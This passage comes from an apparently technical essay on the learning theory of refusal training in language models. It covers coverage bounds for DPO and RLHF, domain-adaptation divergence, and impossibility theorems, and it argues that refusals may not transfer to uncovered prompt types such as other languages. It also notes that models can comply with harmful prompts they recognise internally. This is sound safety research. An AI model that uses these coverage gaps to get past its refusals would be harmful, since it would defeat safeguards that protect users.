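for essentially every target input $x$ and every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$. When $\gamma=0$, the source gives every neighbourhood at least a fixed fraction of its target probability. When $\gamma$ is larger, the source can become much thinner than the target as the neighbourhood shrinks, and transfer is harder.

A bounded density ratio always gives an exponent of $\gamma=0$, but $\gamma$ can be finite even when the ratio is unbounded. For example, if the target is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the source density is proportional to $|x|^2$, the ratio grows without limit near zero, where the source has almost no data, but $\gamma$ is 2. $\gamma$ can even be finite when the target has no density relative to the source, as when source inputs fill a cube and target inputs lie on a flat slice through it. $\gamma$ is infinite if part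 of the target lies at a positive distance from everything the source can produce.

Kpotufe and Martinet prove learning rates in terms of $\gamma$. They assume that the probability of each label changes gradually with distance. In the simplest version, where this change is at most proportional to distance and target inputs spread fairly evenly over $d$ dimensions, $n$ source examples are worth about

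$$n^{(d+2)/(d+2+\gamma)}$$

target examples, ignoring constants. With $d=2$ and $\gamma=4$, 10,000 source examples are worth about 100. A few hundred labelled target examples would then help more than all the source data. With $\gamma=0$ it would take more than 10,000 target examples to make much difference.

A matching lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so perfect knowledge of the density ratios would not improve the rate. Under these assumptions, the scarcity of nearby labelled examples limits learning, and better weights cannot make up for it.

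The result is more useful for reasoning about refusals than for calculating error bounds. In high dimensions, the guarantees are very weak even without a shift. With $d=100$ and no favourable assumption about borderline cases, going from one example to 10,000 shrinks the guaranteed error by only about 9%. The theorem also takes the distance measure as given, and the conclusions depend heavily on that choice. If distance reflects spelling, Swahili prompts are far from English ones, $\gamma$ is infinite and English safety data are nearly useless for Swahili, whereas a distance that reflects meaning may place a translated request very close to the original.

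### When ordinary training is already optimal

Maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a statistical model, chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data is an example, since it raises the probability of the responses in the data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) proves that in an important case of covariate shift, no other method does better by more than a constant factor, even though maximum likelihood uses no weights and ignores the target distribution.

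Their main condition is that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives exactly the true probability of each output for each input. They then bound the excess error on the target, measured by log-likelihood, by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Tr}\big(I_Q\,I_P^{-1}\big),$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $I_P$ and $I_Q$ are Fisher information matrices. $I_P$ measures how precisely source examples determine the parameters, $I_Q$ measures how strongly target predictions depend on them, and the trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Parameters that matter on the target but that the source hardly determines make the bound large. The density ratio does not appear and may be unbounded.

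In linear regression, a shift can increase error far less without reweighting than with it. Suppose the source inputs are standard normal in ten dimensions, and the target has the same spread but its centre is three units away. Then $1+\chi^2=e^9$, or about 8,100, so the standard formula gives 10,000 reweighted source examples an effective sample size of little more than one. The trace rises only from 10 to 19 with the shift, so the expected error of ordinary regression less than doubles. The same linear relationship holds everywhere, so a learner that has found it from source examples can apply it to the target.

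Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer for the target distribution, while a weighted version converges to the best available one. Their analysis of the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio, and this version is less efficient than ordinary maximum likelihood when the model is well specified.

A language model probably meets the main condition but not the others. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to make most problems approximately well specified. This is plausible for refusals, since some setting of several billion parameters surely comes close to any reasonable safety policy. But the theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that $I_P$ is invertible, so that source data provide information about every parameter. If some parameters affect only the response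 to Swahili prompts, and the safety data are all in English, those parameters can take any value without changing the fit, so $I_P$ has no inverse and the bound is infinite again.

A larger model meets the first condition more easily but has more difficulty meeting the others. It has more parameter settings that fit the safety data perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. The training method can affect which of these settings the model ends up with, as in the street-directions experiment that Lambert describes.

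The theorem also requires a large sample. For linear regression with a small shift, the required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For logistic regression, the stated threshold grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, although Ge and colleagues concede that this may not be tight. Even under the linear threshold, a model with 8 billion parameters would need billions of examples. Fine-tuning may effectively change the model in far fewer directions, but the theorem as stated does not cover this case. The theorem does show that a model need not fail on inputs that have low density in the safety data. For instance, if the same parameters control refusals in every language, English examples can determine all of those parameters.

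### Coverage of responses

A preference data set can also contain the right prompts but lack the responses that the model will eventually give to them. As before, $p$ is the model in training and $p_0$ is the frozen reference, now written with the prompt $x$ as well as the response $y$. In the basic theory, the reference also generates the responses that the judges compare. A coverage coefficient measures how large the density ratio for responses, $p(y\mid x)/p_0(y\mid x)$, can become.

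Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage, the strongest form of coverage, and can fail completely without it. Global coverage means that the ratio stays below a constant $C$ for every model that training could produce, every response and every prompt that can occur. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best achievable model is at most proportional to $C$ times the root mean squared error of the rewards it implicitly learns.

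Their counterexample has three possible responses, of which the reference model gives only two. As a safety example, suppose the reference model sometimes refuses and sometimes redirects the user to harmless information, but never fully complies. DPO compares $\log(p/p_0)$ for the two responses in its training data. If both values fall by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, but the lost probability moves to full compliance. With $\beta=0.1$ and an error of only 0.01 in the implicit reward of each response, refusal and redirection together keep a share $e^{-0.1}$ of the probability, about 90.5%. The other 9.5% goes to full compliance, which judges never had a chance to reject because it wasn't in the data.

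Real language models give every response some probability, so the ratio is finite, but it can be very large. If the reference gives a response a probability of $10^{-50}$, a model that always gave that response would have a ratio of $10^{50}$.

Online RLHF has an advantage because it samples responses from the model in training. If full compliance starts to appear, the penalty for moving away from the reference applies to it directly. Song and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards, this penalty limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, which is the average of $\log(p/p_0)$ over the model's own responses, so coverage has to hold only for models within that limit. They also added an online KL penalty to DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. The experiment supports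 the mechanism, though it did not involve refusals.

A limit on the KL divergence still allows very large ratios for a few responses, because the logarithm shrinks them. In the worked example with three kinds of prompt, the KL divergence between deployment and safety data is likewise only 0.55, while the chi-squared divergence is 10.3. To limit such ratios, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a chi-squared penalty. It replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$, where $z=p/p_0$, and clips extreme values. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best model under a KL penalty can give a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times its reference probability. With the extra term, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

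The method needs only single-policy coverage, which means the data must cover the responses of one good model rather than every response that training might reach. For a comparison model $p^*$, such as one that follows the safety policy, the coverage coefficient is the average of $p^*/p_0$ over the responses of $p^*$. This equals $1+\chi^2$, the same quantity that divides the sample size under covariate shift.

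If all refusals count as one response and the comparison model always refuses harmful requests, the coefficient is 2 when the reference already refuses half of those requests and 100 when it refuses 1%. The bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of the ratio of the coefficient to $n$, so the second case needs 50 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. In theory, then, supervised fine-tuning on refusals before preference training makes the later pairs much more informative.

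Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data. Developers often break this assumption. For example, two other models wrote the responses in the Olmo 3 preference pairs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split the data into parts, train a separate DPO model on each, and favour responses to which all the models give a reasonably high probability. Their guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, and they don't need to know who wrote the responses. In a test with responses from a mixture of models, their method had a win rate of 87.2% against the starting Mistral model, compared with 82.8% for the chi-squared method. However, the proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the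 size of both sets. Extending the proof to models that generalize between prompts remains an open problem.

### Prompt types missing from the preference data

These guarantees for DPO and its variants assume that the prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution. By contrast, Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, let both prompts and responses change after the judges have labelled the data. They bound the resulting error in the average reward by

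$$C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{response}}\times(\text{root mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution}).$$

The factor $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the square root of $1+\chi^2$ between deployment prompts and labelled prompts, and $C_{\text{response}}$ measures how far the model's responses have moved from those the judges saw. In the worked example, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 3.4. If the reward model's typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C_{\text{response}}$ is 2, the average reward could be wrong by up to 0.34. Separating the two factors helps with diagnosis because new prompts reduce the first, while a stronger penalty or fresh responses reduce the second.

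If a prompt type makes up 10% of deployment prompts but only one in a million labelled prompts, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is at least 100 and the bound is useless. If the type is absent from the labelled prompts, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is infinite. The table shows what each result implies in that case.

| Result | What the data must cover | Implication for a refusal on an absent prompt type |
|---|---|---|
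| Song and colleagues, on DPO | Every response the trained model might give to prompts that occur in training | The condition can hold in full, because it ignores prompts with zero probability. It guarantees nothing about the refusal. |
| Huang and colleagues, on the chi-squared penalty | The responses of one good model, on the same prompts | The penalty limits drift from the reference on training prompts. It does not teach the model to refuse others. |
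| Barla and colleagues, on combining several models | The responses of one good model, for a finite list of prompts | Each prompt is a separate case, so no training pair affects the response to an absent one. |
| Tang and colleagues, on reward shift | Every deployment prompt and response, with a finite average squared ratio | The reward model may score compliance above refusal, and the bound places no limit on the error. |

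None of these results implies that the refusal will fail. Where they treat prompts separately, the model should keep doing whatever it did before preference training. It should continue to refuse such prompts if supervised fine-tuning had already taught it to, but if the reference model complied, staying close to that model preserves the compliance. Theorists call these methods pessimistic because they discount high reward estimates that the data do not support, but this favours familiar responses, which may be unsafe.

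To make the caution more useful, Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could abstain when their separately trained models fail to agree on a response after a set number of attempts. This might help with prompt types absent from the training data if models trained on different data extrapolate differently, but not if they all inherited the same compliant behaviour from the reference model.

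Training can affect responses that are absent from the data when they share features with responses that are present. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reference that gives each a probability of one third. The responses can be read as full compliance, partial help and refusal. If the data contain only the first two and the judges prefer partial help, training lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. When each weight changes by one unit, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Refusal gains the most despite being absent from the data, and the response the judges preferred becomes less likely. Song and colleagues add that without shared features DPO can raise the probability of bad responses by mistake. A refusal learned on English prompts could extend to Swahili ones in the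 same way if the model represents the two requests with features that training changes together.

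## What divergence bounds promise and what they cannot

A density ratio compares two distributions one kind of prompt at a time, so a single missing kind can make it infinite. Divergence bounds count only the differences between the distributions that some set of refusal rules could detect. They stay finite when the safety data lack some kinds of prompt, but they contain a term that nobody can measure without knowing the right answers in deployment.

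### The bound and its proof

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of rules that training could produce, where each rule assigns "refuse" or "comply" to every prompt. Write $P(h\neq h')$ for the probability that two rules $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a prompt from the source, and $Q(h\neq h')$ for the same probability under the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these probabilities:

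$$d(P,Q)=2\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|.$$

Its full name is the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence, where $\Delta$ stands for the set of prompts on which two rules differ. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any single rule achieves on the source and target together:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

Every rule $f$ in $\mathcal H$ then satisfies

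$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The proof treats the probability that two rules disagree as a distance between them and applies the triangle inequality. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. If $f$ errs on a deployment prompt, then either $h^*$ errs on it too or the two rules disagree, so $R_Q(f)\le R_Q(h^*)+Q(f\neq h^*)$. By the definition of the divergence, $Q(f\neq h^*)$ exceeds $P(f\neq h^*)$ by at most $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$. On the safety data, $f$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so $P(f\neq h^*)\le R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound. The proof does not assume covariate shift, because $\lambda$ includes the effect of any difference between the right answers on the safety data and those in deployment.

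For refusals, $R_P(f)$ is the error rate on prompts like those in the safety data. The divergence measures how far deployment has shifted towards prompts on which plausible refusal rules disagree. If users ask about gardening instead of recipes, and every rule in $\mathcal H$ allows both, the change adds nothing to the divergence. The joint error is small if some rule that training could produce matches the policy on both the safety data and deployment prompts. It is large if the policy differs between the two, or if the available rules are too simple to fit both.

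A richer set of rules lowers $\lambda$ but raises the divergence, because more rules can disagree in more ways. With the richest possible set, half the divergence equals the largest difference in probability that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of prompts. In the worked example with three kinds of prompt, this is 30 percentage points, the drop in plain English from 90% to 60%. With $\lambda=0$, the bound on the deployment error is 2.85% + 30%, or about 33%, while the true error is 10.2%. If the safety data had no unusual formats and their 0.1% share went to other languages, the density ratio would rise from 100 to infinity, but half the divergence would still be 30 points. However, those 30 points are the same for every model, so the bound allows for a 30-point loss even if a model has equal error rates on all three kinds of prompt and would lose nothing in deployment.

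### Estimating the divergence without labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues restrict the comparison to a set of rules partly because no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the unrestricted difference for arbitrary distributions. The restricted version needs only unlabelled prompts. A developer takes equal numbers of prompts from the safety data and from deployment, and trains a classifier to tell which set each prompt came from. If the best such classifier has error rate $e$, half the divergence is

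$$\tfrac12\,d=1-2e .$$

The value of $1-2e$ is 0 for a classifier that guesses at random ($e=0.5$) and 1 for one that never errs. In the worked example, the best classifier labels plain English prompts "safety data" and all others "deployment". It mislabels 10% of the safety prompts and 60% of the deployment prompts, an average of 35%, so the result is $1-0.7$, the same 30 points as before.

The formula holds exactly for a simpler quantity, the $\mathcal H$-divergence, if the classifier comes from $\mathcal H$. The $\mathcal H$-divergence uses the set of prompts that one rule refuses, rather than the set on which two rules disagree. Estimating the divergence in the bound requires a search over all the regions where two rules could disagree, and finding the best classifier is intractable even for linear rules. A worse classifier has a higher error rate and so gives too low a divergence, but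 a guarantee needs a value known to be at least as large as the true divergence.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested the method on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained on one type of product and tested on clothing. Product types that a linear classifier measured as more distant from clothing led to more errors, so the estimate was useful for ranking them. It was less useful as a bound on the error, since the estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was by itself well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They also left out $\lambda$, reasonably assuming that one rule for telling praise from complaint should work for all products. Estimating $\lambda$ would have required labelled clothing reviews, and with enough of those they could have trained on clothing directly.

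They left out the allowance for sampling error as well. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each distribution, it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For their linear rules on 1,600 word features, $v$ is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each domain, the allowance alone is almost 10, though no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews, and the VC dimension of a large neural network is far higher.

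Later bounds mostly have the same problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound on data, and 22 bounds had a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the target. They then computed four bounds for neural networks that classified digits and X-rays, under favourable conditions. All four allowed error rates above 100%. Some became informative when part of the training data was used to choose the reference point from which the bound measures how far training has moved the network. The tightest bound they could compute relied on density ratios, so it requires overlap, which a coverage gap may lack.

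Another approach is to test one trained model instead of measuring the distance for every pair of rules. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, then either certifies a low target error or issues no certificate. It must issue one when the two input distributions are identical, and it guarantees nothing about the error when it does not. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing the divergence is hard in general, but gives efficient tests for a local version that compares the trained model only with rules near it. Some of these tests accept targets far from the training distribution if they have mild properties, so a large shift need not rule out a certificate. But the proofs cover only simple rules,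 such as regions bounded by a few flat surfaces, and training inputs with known distributions. When no available rule is perfect, the certified error still depends on $\lambda$.

### A tiny divergence and a useless rule

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift cannot replace the assumption that $\lambda$ is small. The paper considers a learner with any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and its simplest illustration puts the inputs on a line.

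Suppose twelve prompts occupy positions 0 to 11. Those at odd positions are the safety data, and the right answer to each is "comply". Those at even positions are the deployment prompts, and the right answer to each is "refuse".

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Target | Source | Target | Source | … | Target | Source |
| Right answer | Refuse | Comply | Refuse | Comply | … | Refuse | Comply |

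The learner can choose only a cut-off, refusing every prompt to the left of it and complying with the rest. A cut-off at the far left complies with every prompt, so it makes no errors on the safety data but is wrong on all six deployment prompts. The only other cut-off that makes no errors on the safety data lies between 0 and 1, and it is wrong on five of the six deployment prompts.

The divergence is too small to serve as a warning. Two cut-offs disagree on a stretch of neighbouring positions, which contains at most one more prompt from one distribution than from the other. With six prompts in each distribution, half the divergence is therefore 1/6. With 1,000 in each, it would be 1/1,000, and a classifier of this type could hardly tell the two sets apart. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no prompt belongs to both distributions and so none has two different right answers.

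The bound still holds because $\lambda$ is large. The best compromise puts the cut-off just after 0 and has a joint error of 5/6. Adding the source error, which is zero, and half the divergence, which is 1/6, gives a bound of exactly 1. A developer who had measured only the source error and the divergence would not have detected the problem.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that a cleverer learner would do no better in the worst case. They consider two possible policies that agree on every source prompt, but one requires refusal for every target prompt and the other requires compliance. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answers, and its two error rates on target prompts add up to 100%. At least one is therefore 50% or more, which is no better than chance. More source examples or unlabelled target prompts don't help.

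They prove a similar theorem for the case where $\lambda$ is small but the divergence is not. The table gives the result for each pair of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee successful learning? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small $\lambda$ | Yes |
| Small divergence and covariate shift | No |
| Small $\lambda$ and covariate shift | No |

When the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, covariate shift is redundant. When either is large, covariate shift does not make up for it.

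### Prompts that almost never repeat

Covariate shift restricts the correct labels only for inputs that both distributions can produce. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the source and target samples are unlikely to share any input. Any labels in the two samples are then consistent with covariate shift.

Prompts are an extreme case because almost all long prompts are unique. A policy that kept every answer in the safety data and reversed the right answer to every other prompt would be absurd, but no comparison of the two samples could show that it violated the covariate shift assumption. Requiring the supports to overlap does not help. The interleaved example is essentially unchanged if each deployment prompt has a minute probability under the source, since a finite source sample would almost never include one.

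Grouping prompts gives the covariate shift assumption some content. If a request in English and its Swahili translation count as the same input, the assumption implies that they have the same right answer. This is probably true of most requests, but the reason to believe it is what people already know about translation and harm, which they build in when they choose the groups. The assumption is not useful for refusals until some such structure links the prompts in the safety data to those outside it.

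A limit on the density ratio is one kind of structure that bounds deployment error. If no ratio exceeds $W$, then $R_Q(f)\le W\,R_P(f)$, because reweighting multiplies each part of the source error by at most $W$. In the worked example $W$ is 100, so a model with a source error of 0.01% would have a deployment error of at most 1%. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) proves more generally that, under certain conditions on the two distributions, a learnable set of rules stays learnable under covariate shift with only polynomially more training data. This theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which allow pairs of distributions that break such conditions.

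A guarantee can also rely on similarity between neighbouring inputs. A nearest-neighbour learner gives each new input the label of the closest training example. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a guarantee for this learner under covariate shift and a limited density ratio. The learner's expected target error is at most twice the lowest achievable error, plus terms that depend on the labelling function and the number of dimensions. In the interleaved example, the nearest safety prompt always has the wrong answer. For real prompts, the guarantee is useful only if the nearest safety example usually has the right answer, which again depends on how distance is measured. Features that a model learned in pretraining may provide a suitable measure.

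### How reweighting can make matters worse

If the safety data under-represent the prompts that occur in deployment, giving those prompts more weight can still make the results worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two problems that look the same to the learner, where reweighting completely solves one and ruins performance on the other.

Suppose we score prompts from 0 to 1 by how alarming they look, and the safety data is spread evenly over that range. The right answer is "comply" below 0.7, "refuse" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "comply" again above 0.9, where the prompts are lurid but harmless fiction. The learner again chooses a cut-off, this time complying below it and refusing above it. On the safety data, the best cut-off is 0.7, which gives the wrong answer only in the top tenth of the range. Now suppose all deployment prompts come from that top tenth.

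| Right answer in deployment | Error after ordinary training | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse | 0% | 100% |

Reweighting makes the learner ignore everything below 0.9 and move the cut-off to 1, so it complies with every deployment prompt. Complying is right if those prompts are also fiction, but wrong if they are real requests for help with something dangerous. The labelled safety data and the unlabelled deployment prompts are identical in the two cases, so the learner cannot distinguish them.

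The second row involves concept shift, since prompts above 0.9 have different right answers in the two distributions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remove this difference by interleaving the source and target prompts in the top tenth, as on the line of twelve. No prompt then has two right answers, and covariate shift holds in both cases, but the learner still cannot tell the two cases apart. The harm from reweighting depends on the learner being limited to a single cut-off. A large language model could fit all three parts of the range, in which case reweighting would help or harm it less.

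### Pairing uncovered prompts with covered ones

Concept shift is hard to define for kinds of prompts that the safety data do not contain. Measuring it requires comparing $P(y\mid x)$ with $Q(y\mid x)$, but $P(y\mid x)$ is arbitrary wherever the source gives $x$ zero probability. Chen and Xia avoid this problem in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) by comparing each target input with source inputs near it. They extended the work in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026).

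The pairs come from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another when moving probability costs more over longer distances. A small added penalty makes the solution unique. Let $S_x$ be the total cost, which is roughly the average distance between paired inputs, and let $S_y$ be the average difference between their right answers. Suppose the model gives a probability of refusal, and count its error as the distance from the right answer, with 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "comply". The bound is then

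$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+L_f\,S_x+S_y ,$$

where $L_f$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most that its refusal probability can change per unit of distance. The triangle inequality again explains why. The error on a target prompt is at most the error on its source partner, plus the change in the model's output between them, plus the change in the right answer. Averaging over all pairs gives the result.

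In an invented example, the source error is 3%, the average distance is 0.4 and the Lipschitz constant is 0.5. If the right answers differ in 5% of pairs, the deployment error is at most 3% + 20% + 5%, or 28%. On the line of interleaved prompts, each target prompt is close to its partner, but the right answers differ in every pair, so $S_y$ is 1 and the bound is again useless. This case had counted as covariate shift with a tiny divergence, but it now counts as severe concept shift, which describes the problem better.

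In 2026, Chen and Xia tested the bound by training a small network to predict the heat stability of enzymes from 60 families and applying it to 120 others. The bound followed the actual errors closely. According to the bound, the poor transfer came mainly from changes in the relationship between inputs and outputs, which a measure of the inputs alone would have missed. On photographs, drawings and other styles of image, the bound rose and fell with the error but was much higher.

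Refusals present two further difficulties. Estimating $S_y$ requires target prompts labelled with the right answers, and a developer who has these can run the model on them and count the errors. The bound may still help explain those errors, but it can't predict them from unlabelled prompts. Lipschitz constants are also hard to determine for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For large image networks, Chen and Xia measure distance between the network's internal representations and apply the bound to its simple final layer. The equivalent for a language model would be a linear classifier that predicts "refuse" or "comply" from the model's activations. A guarantee for that classifier may not hold for the model's response, since Aziz and colleagues found that models can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally and still comply with the harmful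 ones.

### Whether mistake bounds are computable

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that a model's alignment mistakes can be impossible to bound for computational reasons. They treat writing a safe response as a sequence of yes-or-no predictions about whether each candidate token belongs in the response, and count the wrong predictions.

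If a learner knows that the safe response is one of 1,024 candidates, it can predict whatever most of the remaining candidates imply. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. Littlestone's dimension is the exact number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make, which may be well below 10 if the candidates have a lot in common. In 2017, Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor for every full table of candidates and tokens. Their proof assumes a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Spelda and Stritecky conclude from this theorem that one cannot predict whether a response will be safe before generating and inspecting it.

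The theorem is sound, but it gives only weak support to the conclusion about language models. Computing the dimension is hard in general, but this does not imply that it is hard for the tables that real safety policies produce. The dimension also describes an ideal learner on its worst sequence, whereas a developer usually wants to know how often a particular model refuses a particular kind of prompt. The developer can get a good estimate of that rate by generating and inspecting a few hundred responses, without computing the dimension. Spelda and Stritecky see the hardness as an advantage because attackers cannot compute the bound either, but attackers can still try prompts until one works.

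### No guarantee is not a forecast of failure

None of these results predicts that a model will answer harmful prompts outside its safety data. Suppose a model's safety data were entirely in English and its users wrote only in Amharic. A classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, so half the divergence would be about 1, and the bound would allow any error rate for every model. Yet the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested had very different refusal rates in languages with little web text. The bound cannot explain that difference, because the divergence depends on the prompts and the set of possible rules, not on which of those rules a model has learned.

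The impossibility theorems are also worst-case results: they show that every learner does badly on some policy, though that policy may be bizarre. A policy that keeps the same answers in translation is far more plausible than one that matches it on all the English examples but reverses the answers in translation. A learner that favours the plausible policy can do well in practice even though the safety data doesn't guarantee it, because the knowledge that makes the policy plausible comes from outside that data.

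Predicting failure requires a further assumption about what the model does when the safety data do not determine its response, such as that it keeps complying as it did before safety training. If the training has made the model refuse anything close in meaning to a harmful request, most of those failures do not occur. Both cases are compatible with the same safety data, deployment prompts and divergence.

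## The size gap between pretraining corpora and safety data

Mismatched generalization is a claim about breadth, but the usual evidence for it is a difference in size. Developers pretrain models on trillions of tokens and use perhaps a hundred thousand examples to teach them to refuse. Olmo 3's developers released the data for every training stage, which allows an unusually exact comparison. According to the *Olmo 3* report, the main pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The table shows how many prompts in later stages came from three safety sets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly.

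| Stage (7-billion-parameter models) | All prompts | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Think | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuning, Instruct | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Preference pairs, Think | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Preference pairs, Instruct | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, Think | 104,869 | No safety category | – |
| Reinforcement learning, Instruct | 171,950 | No safety category | – |

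Converting these counts to tokens requires a guess about length. Fine-tuning the Instruct model took 3.4 billion tokens. If its safety examples are average in length, they contain about 174 million tokens, and the pretraining corpus is about 34,000 times as large. The Think model's fine-tuning data includes long reasoning and totals 45.4 billion tokens, so the same calculation gives a ratio of 3,300. But refusals are probably shorter than worked math solutions. At 200 tokens per safety example, the Instruct ratio would be about 270,000. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand.

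The label "safety" is imprecise too. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the training part of WildGuardMix as 86,759 items that mix harmful prompts with benign ones, and refusals with compliant responses. Some safety examples therefore teach a model when not to refuse. General data sets also contain unlabelled refusals. Before adding safety examples to a general fine-tuning set, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed responses with phrases such as "I apologize, but", which left about 300,000 examples.

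Pretraining corpora now also contain material that used to be reserved for fine-tuning. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a data mix of about 23 trillion tokens, including roughly 1.6 trillion tokens of fine-tuning-style examples in mathematics, code and general subjects, which the model sees three to six times. Those 1.6 trillion tokens are about 35 times as many as in the whole fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3 Think. NVIDIA's pretraining data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include synthetic text about moral scenarios, which may well affect refusals although people would not usually count it as safety data.

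### Why the ratio predicts little

Every skill that developers add after pretraining has a similar ratio of pretraining data to fine-tuning data. The Instruct fine-tuning data contain 136,833 prompts for precise instruction following, not many more than the safety prompts. The finished 7-billion-parameter model scores about 86% on IFEval, the instruction-following test its developers used during development, and 32% on IFBench, which they held out. Part of the difference may be because IFBench is harder, but the ratio can't explain any of the difference because it is the same for both tests.

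Coverage matters more than the ratio. The Instruct data include 227,579 examples of tool use, while the three safety sets consist of chat prompts. Adding another 110,000 chat prompts to the safety sets would halve the ratio but still leave out harmful tasks that involve tools. A few thousand harmful tool-use tasks would cover part of that gap, even though they would barely change the ratio. The effective sample size reflects this difference because it depends on where the examples lie as well as how many there are.

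The number of examples needed also depends on how complicated the rule is. Suppose that, given the pretrained model, $b$ bits are enough to write down a refusal rule, and that the rule fits all $n$ safety examples. A standard result in learning theory states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(f)\;\le\;\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The size of the pretraining corpus does not appear in this bound and matters only indirectly. A model that has already learned useful concepts may allow a much shorter description of the rule, so a larger corpus can reduce the number of safety examples needed even though it widens the size gap.

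Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how short such descriptions can be. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly makes it accessible. The researchers define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, where the program can use the model's weights. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they searched for short programs made from compressed training examples, prompts or small changes to the weights.

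A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. None of the pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. The best scores on instruction following required a much larger program, slightly over 10 million bits. The experiments did not include refusals, so it is unclear whether refusing is more like solving mathematics problems or following instructions.

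With 95% confidence, a 4,358-bit refusal rule that fits all 110,295 safety examples in the Instruct data has an error rate of at most 2.7% on similar prompts. For a 10-million-bit rule, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. "Refuse if the request seems harmful" might need few bits if the model already represents harmfulness, but a policy with many exceptions for medicine, fiction and security research would need more. Neither figure applies to prompts unlike the safety data, because the bound limits only $R_P(f)$.

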